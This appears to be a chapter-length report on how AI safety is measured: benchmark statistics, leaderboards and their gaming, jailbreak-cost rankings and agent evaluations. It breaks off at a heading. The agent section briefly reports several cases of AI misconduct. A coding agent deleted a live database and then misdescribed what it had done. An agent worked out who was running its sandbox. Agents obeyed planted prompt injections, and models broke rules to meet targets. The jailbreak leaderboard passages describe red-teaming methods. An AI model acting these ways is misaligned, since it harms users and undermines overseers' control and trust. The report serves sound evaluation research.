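
Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Reviewers coded 46 papers twice as a check. Agreement between reviewers was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

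| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Scored at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used a language model as a grader, at least partly | 17.1% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
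| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The last figure is the most worrying, because the calculation takes only one line. Without it, readers of the other 84% can't easily tell whether two models really differ or whether the gap is due to chance in which questions were selected. The definitions are also weaker than the first row suggests, because nearly half concern phenomena whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

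Only 8.1% of the benchmarks in the review were about alignment, and the review leaves out tests that companies release outside conferences. But Yu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the safety benchmarks they examined. Only 38% of these based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 68% tested single exchanges, although people usually talk to chatbots over several turns.

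### Weighing each item

A percentage score counts every item equally, however much or little it reveals. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from human testing, estimates how informative each item is. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it.

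On an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with ability 2 passes 88% of the time and a model with ability 0 passes 12% of the time. If the discrimination is only 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item is much less useful for telling the two models apart. The information in an item is *a*² × P × (1 − P), where *a* is the discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. It is greatest when P is 50%, and an item that every model passes is nearly useless for comparing them.

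*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 items and 192 models. The UK AI Security Institute, where two of the four authors work, published the study in August 2026. A model "passed" an item by giving the response that the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal, so "ability" here can simply mean caution.

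The researchers looked for a few underlying factors that would account for the differences between the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variation, and three together explained 77%.

- **Refusal strictness** covers HarmBench and two other tests of harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, lies at the opposite end.
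- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and, oddly, Do-Not-Answer, another test of harmful requests.
- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and a test of health questions.

The first factor can distort average scores. A model that refuses more requests of every kind does better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, so a company that averages several refusal tests with only one over-refusal test can raise its "safety score" by making the model less helpful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the factors separately and justifying the weights in any average.

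The other two factors are less convincing. The third factor contains the only two benchmarks in the study graded by phrase matching. Language models grade all four benchmarks in the first factor, and smaller purpose-built models grade both in the second. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the graders. The researchers describe the factor names as summaries of statistical patterns and say they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three.

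The evidence for the savings is stronger. In an adaptive test, software picks the most informative next item based on the answers so far. About ten items were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench and two other benchmarks, which cut costs by 97–99%. The estimates had errors 18–34% smaller than those from ten random items. This advantage disappears as tests get longer, and at 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. A short test also has every flaw of the long one. Its main benefit is that developers can run it throughout training instead of only before a release. The same statistics can also flag some models that underperform on purpose, a problem covered in a later section.

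*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, gives another reason not to merge safety scores. Capability benchmarks with the same label tended to rank models in a similar order, but benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, bias or safety detection often did not. Some pairs were unrelated, and some ranked models in opposite orders. The tests may still be good, since "bias" may cover several different things, but anyone making a claim about "bias" needs to name the benchmark it comes from.

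### Contamination

Many benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from the internet, so benchmark questions and answers can end up in the training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not work out. This would make a model look more dangerous than it is on WMDP. A model that had learned to refuse the published requests in a refusal test would look safer than it is, which is the worse mistake.

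Researchers usually detect contamination indirectly, by changing the questions. Models score much lower on newly written problems similar to those in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem changed scores drastically. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* reports that one model's score fell from 85.2% on WMDP's biology questions to 80.1% on a paraphrased version. Memorised wording could explain the drop, but so could a different mix of questions, because the paraphrased set is more than a third smaller.

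Contamination can also happen without any leak. Developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and over the years those techniques come to suit that test.

Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items secret, checking for contamination when a benchmark is first built, and adding a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps developers filter the benchmark out of their training data. Software can also generate new items for each test, but this makes it harder to compare a model with its predecessors. Outsiders can't check secret items for errors, and Li, Pan and colleagues published WMDP partly because private tests were holding back research on reducing misuse. A public set with a smaller secret set is probably the best compromise, since a large gap between the two scores is a warning sign of contamination.

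### Saturation

Small differences near the top of a scale mean very little. On 200 prompts, a score of 99% is only two prompts better than 98%. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its standard tests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated". It now reports results on conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. Most of these run over several turns, according to the GPT-5 system card.

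The harder set separates models better, but its builders chose cases that existing models handled badly. Its error rates therefore exaggerate how often an ordinary user would see a failure. They also can't be compared with scores from the old tests to measure progress over time.

Item response theory can keep a benchmark useful for longer. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used it to analyse six safety benchmarks and could distinguish models whose ordinary scores clustered near the maximum. The method works because it gives more weight to failures on items that separate models well, but it can't help once every model passes every item.

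WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so only low scores are reassuring. Once most strong models score high, the benchmark is saturated and developers need harder questions. xAI's policy lists two such tests alongside WMDP: the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory skills, and BioLP-bench, in which a model must find a mistake in a laboratory protocol and explain it in its own words.

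### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmark scores rise simply because models become more capable. If they do, a company can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of these scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Next, they measured how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings and −100% exactly opposite ones.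 For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular falsehoods | 81.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −31.4% |
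| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

One study found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with capability. WMDP scores are too, but in the opposite direction, because more capable models know more about dangerous biology and so look less safe. Nobody could therefore use WMDP to pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

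A benchmark's metric can matter as much as its subject. For example, a model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across language models, because its formula also rewards correct answers. Root mean square calibration error, which doesn't include that reward, correlated with accuracy at only 20.1%.

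One reply is that a property can be real and still improve with capability. For example, a model that knows more probably repeats fewer falsehoods. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that such problems will shrink as models grow, so safety researchers should work on the ones that won't. This is a good argument about where to focus research, but it matters much less to a hospital choosing a chatbot, which wants fewer falsehoods whatever the cause.

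The correlations may also depend on which models the researchers picked. Their 26 ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and capability differences are bound to dominate over such a wide range. Results could differ among today's leading models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* shows how unstable correlations from small samples can be. Two benchmarks seemed to rank seven models in roughly opposite orders (a correlation of −0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1), but with 18 models the correlation was close to zero (0.02).

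Ren and colleagues want the builders of each new safety benchmark to report how its scores correlate with capability, and to design tests in which bigger models don't automatically do better. Kearns found that the main factor in a large collection of benchmark scores mostly reflected model size, and built a statistical model that estimates the effect of size separately from specific abilities. Reporting the correlation is easy and should be routine. A low correlation doesn't guarantee a good benchmark, though, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

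### What a benchmark can say about the biology question

A benchmark is most useful for assessing biological risk when the score is low. A model that scored near 25% on WMDP's biology questions, despite a serious effort by testers to bring out its best performance, would probably be little help to an untrained person attempting dangerous work. Strong open models now score around 86%, so the benchmark can't show whether they are dangerous.

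Refusal benchmarks provide limited evidence of safety. StrongREJECT has no separate category for biological weapons, and by design its requests are ones that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A perfect score would therefore not show whether a model withholds the rarer knowledge that an attacker would need.

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer than WMDP to measuring practical help, because it asks about problems that come up at the laboratory bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a frontier model's score of 43.8% on troubleshooting questions, against 22.1% for experts. A novice would need help with troubleshooting, so this result is more alarming than a high score on WMDP. But the model was answering clear questions written by virologists. A novice would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it accurately enough to get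 useful advice, and then carry out that advice by hand.

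## Leaderboards

Benchmark results often reach the public as a ranking. Whoever produces the ranking has to choose which tests to include and how to combine their scores. A public ranking also gives developers something to compete over, which a score in a technical report rarely does.

### Choosing and combining tests

Developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with its predecessor. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) instead tested every model on the same five benchmarks, which together covered six kinds of risk, including violence, fraud and deception.

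The simplest way to combine tests is to average them. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One test measures resistance to jailbreaks, another measures overconfidence on hard academic questions, and a third counts harmful actions in text adventure games. Averaging is itself a choice to weight every test equally. A model that becomes 12 points less overconfident improves its index by two points, the same as one that becomes 12 points harder to jailbreak, though few people would value those improvements equally.

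The choice of tests can matter just as much. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced several of the tests in its Intelligence Index, and the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. That index measures capability, but changing the tests could affect a safety index in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57, a lead that slightly different weights could probably reverse.

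### Ranking by votes

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, ranks models by human votes. A user types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the user picks the better reply or declares a tie.

Ranking models by win rate would be unfair, because they face different opponents. Suppose model A beats model B in 150 of 200 votes, and B beats model C in 20 of 30. B has won 70 of its 230 votes (30%) and C has won 10 of its 30 (33%). C would rank above B, even though B won two-thirds of the votes between them.

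Arena avoids this with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single rating, *R*. On the scale that Arena uses, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points gives the stronger side a 64% chance. Software looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. In the example, A beat B three times for every loss, which puts it 191 points ahead. B beat C twice for every loss, which puts it 120 points ahead. A is therefore 311 points above C and should win six votes in seven against it, even though the two were never compared directly.

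The prediction assumes that one number describes a model's strength against every opponent. It could fail if A were better at code and C at poetry. It also depends on shared opponents, which can disappear. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 205 of 243 public models had silently dropped out of the voting, while the official list of retired models had 47. They argue that such removals make the ratings less reliable, especially for open models, which made up 64% of the silent removals.

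An Arena rating measures voters' preferences, not safety. Someone who asks for dangerous help would probably vote against a refusal, so a model might rank higher by refusing less. Most voters also couldn't tell whether a laboratory protocol would work.

### The best of 27

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues mainly object to private testing. Using data on two million votes, they found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased variants of their models on Arena and published only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

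Choosing the best score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true rating plus an error that depends on which votes happened to come in. Suppose the 27 errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that one error is below *x* standard deviations, the chance that all 27 are below *x* is Φ(*x*)²⁷. This equals one half when Φ(*x*) is about 0.975, which means *x* is about 1.95. The average is slightly higher than this midpoint, because the largest error is occasionally very large:

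average of the largest error = ∫ *x* · 27 · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)²⁶ d*x* ≈ 2.0

Here φ is the normal density. A company that tests 27 identical variants and publishes the best score will therefore overstate the true rating by about two standard deviations on average.

In its public reply, Arena estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The best score among 50 equally good variants is on average about 2.25 standard deviations too high, so an 11-point boost implies a standard deviation of roughly 5 points, if Arena meant 3,000 votes per variant. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, the error would be √3 times larger, and the best of 27 variants would gain about 17 points. The model's predicted win rate against an equally good model would then be 52% instead of 50%. Users would hardly notice that difference,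 but the extra points could move a model past rivals that are only a few points ahead.

Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere competes on Arena and employs many of the paper's researchers, an interest that the paper discloses.

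Part of the dispute concerns two scores for the same model, 1069 and 1054. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are not evidence of a real difference. But this also supports the critics' case, because two identical entries differed by 15 points through chance alone, and a company free to hide one score would publish the higher one.

New votes correct for a variant's lucky score, but not for a company tuning its models to voters' tastes. If the 27 variants really differ, the company learns which style voters like and can build more of it. Arena's operators call this "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit people's preferences, according to The Decoder. That defence is reasonable when the public gets the model that won the votes. However, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had used a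 version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the public one. The ranking therefore applied to a model that readers couldn't use.

Large companies also get more data to practise on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses a language model as judge. The experiment therefore can't show how far a model would rise in Arena's rankings, which are based on human votes, but it suggests that practice on Arena's prompts helps with similar prompts.

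The critics wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires neither. Companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they haven't released. But Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in, and it keeps a public list of retired models. A company that wants a score listed before launch must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

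### Balancing refusals against usefulness

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. If the score left out harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first.

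The four models and the weights in this example are invented:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score on refusals alone | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% weight on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Cautious | 95% | 70% | 95 | 82.5 | 90 |
| Balanced | 88% | 96% | 88 | 92 | 89.6 |
| Permissive | 70% | 99% | 70 | 84.5 | 75.8 |

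Each scoring rule produces a different winner. The cautious model overtakes the balanced one once refusals carry more than about 79% of the weight. With 80% on refusals, the model that refuses everything no longer wins, but it still beats the permissive one, even though it is useless as a product. A weighted average gives a model that always refuses a score equal to the weight on refusals, whereas multiplying the two rates would give it zero.

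Including both harmful and harmless requests should also bring the score closer to measuring a model's ability to tell them apart. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that refusal strictness was one of the three factors behind differences in safety scores, and averaging results on the two kinds of request should partly cancel it out. The harmless requests must be hard enough, though. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests with unsafe lookalikes, was part of Stanford's 2024 ranking, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks it as saturated.

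The Safety Index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This restriction makes the scoring easier to defend, but it also makes a high score weak evidence of how a model handles borderline requests, such as a virology student's question about transmission. Nvidia and Microsoft helped write the list of risks behind the index, and both develop models, so they have an interest in which harms count.

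The Future of Life Institute's similarly named AI Safety Index grades companies instead of models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first in the summer edition with a C+.

### The cost of breaking a safeguard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. It ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as "universal" if it gets harmful help on at least 75% of the requests in one field. The threshold is high because an attacker with a real project would need answers to many questions.

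The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields. Software then combined publicly known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. Because running every attack on every request would have cost too much, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per field, then tried those that worked at least half the time on 24 new ones. The attacks that passed this second round were run on all 72.

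The expected cost is roughly

price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts needed to check each attack

The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278. The red teamer's 500 attacks did far better, with 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

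Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who screens attacks one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak. This estimate discounts attacks that are near-copies of one another.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
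| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The order of the models is much more reliable than the dollar figures. If the attacker skips the quick screening, Grok's costs rise to between $719 and $954 and Gemini's to between $1,900 and $6,200. The team also varied the other assumptions, and the ranking never changed. All the figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they don't reflect what a real criminal would pay.

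The $14,200 figure is a lower bound for cases in which the testers found no working attack. It rests on the same reasoning as the "divide 3 by the number of prompts" rule for benchmarks, which is that the sample could have missed a few working attacks. The bound applies only to the kinds of attack tested, and the team left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, which can be particularly effective against strong safeguards. The leaderboard also doesn't show which of the two best models is safer, because the same lower bound applies to both.

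The biology column is the weakest part of the evidence, though its results look reassuring for all four models. The testers checked their automatic grader against human labels on 600 replies. It rarely raised a false alarm (2.3%), but it missed 33% of the real successes in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. If those misses were spread at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would appear to work on only 67% and would fall short of the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten attacks did pass the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but some universal biology jailbreaks may still have gone uncounted. Timm and colleagues are probably right that grader errors don't change the comparison between models, because the miss rates for Gemini and the older Grok were nearly the same. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct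 or would help anyone.

### Closed models with filters, open models without

FAR.AI tested only closed models, through the companies' own services, so its scores reflect both trained refusals and filters. Artificial Analysis ranks closed and open models in one list. It also tests closed models through their companies' services, but it runs open models on its own machines without safety classifiers. It does this to simulate what a motivated attacker would face, since someone who downloads a model doesn't have to install a filter.

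The comparison is fair for judging which model a determined person could misuse most easily today. But the ranking can mislead someone who wants to know which developer trained its model more carefully. Suppose a closed model refuses 80% of harmful requests by itself and the company's filter catches half of the rest, for a total of 90%. An open model that refuses 85% without a filter would rank lower, although its training is better. A hospital that planned to run the open model behind a good filter would also underrate it.

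Separate scores for the model and the whole system would solve most of this. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a FAR.AI article, argues that companies should report safety results both before and after they add safeguards. In its example, which uses older models, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same on WMDP's chemistry questions. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests that the researchers built from those questions, and o1 with fewer than 15%. The article concludes that o1 seemed safe to offer as a controlled service only if OpenAI kept the weights secure, a condition that a single combined score would have hidden.

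Outsiders can add a standard filter to an open model and retest it, but they usually can't remove the filter from a closed model, so they need the company's cooperation to compare its results with and without the filter.

### What publicity does to developers

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI hopes that a public ranking will make security "a race worth winning". It points out that attackers who meet a refusal will probably try another model, so the weakest widely available model matters most. A leaderboard puts pressure on that model's developer. FAR.AI also suggests that governments could require a minimum standard when they buy AI systems, which would give companies a reason to fix weak safeguards even if they had no hope of ranking first.

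Attackers can use the same ranking to choose which models to target. FAR.AI limited this risk by sending the full report to the companies before publication and removing details of the successful attacks from the public version. Attackers could probably identify the weak models without the ranking if finding a reliable jailbreak costs less than $300.

Competition can also lead companies to improve their scores more than their products. Meta's 27 variants show how much effort a company will put into a ranking. On a safety leaderboard, a developer could train its model to refuse the kinds of request in the test and neglect the rest. Private questions make this harder. Artificial Analysis built 60% of its new capability index from tests with private questions or answers, and Gray Swan also keeps the test items private in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, another public record of safety results.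 FAR.AI instead publishes the general types of attack that a model should withstand. It wants developers to prepare for these attacks because they are already in circulation, but once every company has done so, the ranking will need harder ones.

There is little evidence yet on whether safety rankings change what developers do. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but the number of universal jailbreaks in the other fields was similar or higher. FAR.AI tested both versions before it published the leaderboard, so the ranking can't have caused the improvement in biology. A company could also advertise such results selectively. For example, xAI could truthfully have announced that its new model had eliminated these biology jailbreaks, without mentioning chemistry or explosives.

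## Agent evaluations

Most leaderboard scores depend on what a model writes. An agent can also change files, send messages and run programs, sometimes with serious results. Bisconti and colleagues collect several reported cases. In one, a coding agent from Replit wiped a live database when nobody was supposed to change the code. The loss affected over 1,200 executives and companies, and the agent then described its actions inaccurately. Agent evaluations test for failures like this before release. They also measure how much an agent could do for someone who wanted to cause harm.

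### The parts of an agent test

Capture-the-flag challenges are a standard test of hacking ability. Evaluators build a simulated company network, hide a string of text (the "flag") on a protected machine, and tell the model to retrieve it.

The task consists of an instruction and the starting state of the network. The scaffold passes the instruction to the model, runs any command in the model's reply, returns the output, and repeats this until the model finishes or runs out of budget. The model can use only the tools whose commands the scaffold accepts, perhaps a terminal and a web browser.

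Bisconti and colleagues write an agent system as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H is the "harness" (their word for the scaffold) and E is the environment. At each step, the model receives an observation of the environment and requests an action. The harness checks the request and carries it out, which changes the environment. A score therefore describes all three parts. The same model may be harmless in a harness that only lets it read files and destructive in one that gives it a full command line.

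The agent works inside a sandbox, usually a virtual machine or container, which should keep its actions away from real systems. Agents can still learn more from a sandbox than evaluators intend. In April 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported on putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent worked out whose platform it was on, who one of the operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

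Evaluators also limit how long an agent can run or how much computing it can use. AISI found that raising its computing limits changed how capable agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. An agent may fail only because it reached the limit, so a score means little unless the limit is reported with it.

Software records every message, command and output in a transcript. The grader then checks the final state, in this case by comparing the agent's submitted text with the real flag, so an agent can't pass just by claiming success. For long tasks, evaluators often also count completed steps, because a "fail" alone doesn't distinguish an agent that got nowhere from one that nearly finished.

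### Tests of ability and tests of conduct

The distinction between capability and propensity applies to agents too. Evaluators test an agent's capability by switching off filters and giving it ample resources, and test its propensity to misbehave by giving it a reason to do so and observing what it does. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for propensity tests, which is narrower than common usage. Under this definition, a company could report excellent safety results for a model with very dangerous capabilities.

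Models' scores on hacking tests have risen quickly. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI's account of its spring tests, no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag challenge before April 2025. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes are enough to establish that the model could complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

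Other ability tests cover biology and autonomous replication, where an agent tries to copy itself to new machines. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a published paper and limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools offers much less protection.

Tests of conduct differ mainly in where the pressure to misbehave comes from. In AgentHarm, the user makes a harmful request. Li and colleagues cite results in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 48–55% of these tasks without a jailbreak and 73% with a general-purpose jailbreak template. In InjecAgent, the user is innocent, but someone else has planted instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. GPT-4 followed these instructions 24–47% of the time. ODCV-Bench gives agents a performance target that conflicts with a rule, and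 some leading models broke the rule even though they recognised they were breaking it.

Agents can also cause harm when nobody is trying to make them, for example by sending an email to the wrong person. In ToolEmu's tests, even the safest agent made potentially harmful mistakes with its tools 23.9% of the time. These figures come from models that companies have since replaced, so they are more useful for showing what each test measures than for judging current agents.

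An agent can appear safe in a test because it can't do the harmful task. For example, an agent that can't work out how to transfer money won't transfer it to a criminal, and a careless reader could mistake that for good judgement. Bisconti and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report success on harmless tasks alongside the rate of unsafe outcomes.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures autonomous ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. The model may finish these tasks much faster than people do.

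To calculate it, METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of software tasks. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

*t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is 50%. This is the item response formula used for benchmarks, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty.

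*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5, an older model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points make *k* about 0.81. The curve then predicts 66% success on tasks that take a person one hour, 26% on tasks that take eight hours, and 99% only on tasks that take about 30 seconds. The model is therefore far from reliable on two-hour tasks, despite its two-hour horizon.

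In January 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's inventors, gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By then METR was running short of hard tasks. Most of the tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones.

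The revision also changed the estimated speed of progress. METR's earlier estimate was that horizons doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the new data, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In a year, a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes would grow to about 16 hours at the old rate and 48 hours at the new one. AISI also found that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

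The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, although some tasks have only a few attempts and others have none that succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation in November. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the horizon for Opus 4.5 anywhere from about two to eleven hours.

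The doubling time could still be biased if METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger programmers, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

METR's time horizons also depend on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 25-minute figure falls within this flat range, where a small change in success rate would change the horizon a lot.

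Horizons are hardest to measure for the newest models. Estimating a horizon requires a mix of successes and failures, and a model that solves nearly everything provides few failures. Adding harder tasks means paying experts to spend days or weeks on each one. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR's own November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that progress is rapid and increasingly difficult to measure.

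### Repeated runs

An agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. If it succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all *n* runs is *p*ⁿ. With a 90% success rate per run, the chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of succeeding in all eight, an agent would need a success rate of about 98.7% per run.

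For an attacker, one success may be enough. If an agent's success rate is *p*, its chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 5% success rate gives a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Such an agent can be too unreliable for a business but still useful to a criminal who can keep retrying. For dangerous tasks, evaluators should therefore report at least the average success rate and the chance of any success within a stated number of attempts.

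An agent's average score across tasks doesn't show whether its failures are confined to particular tasks. An agent that scores 90% on a set of ten tasks might always complete nine and always fail the tenth, so a user could learn to avoid that task and rely on the agent for the rest. It might instead have a 90% chance of completing each task, in which case none is safe to leave unsupervised. Evaluators have to run the same tasks repeatedly to distinguish these cases.

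The formulas also assume that one run doesn't affect another. Agents that share an account, a file store or the internet can break that assumption, as AISI discovered in July 2026.

### Whether agent safety benchmarks agree

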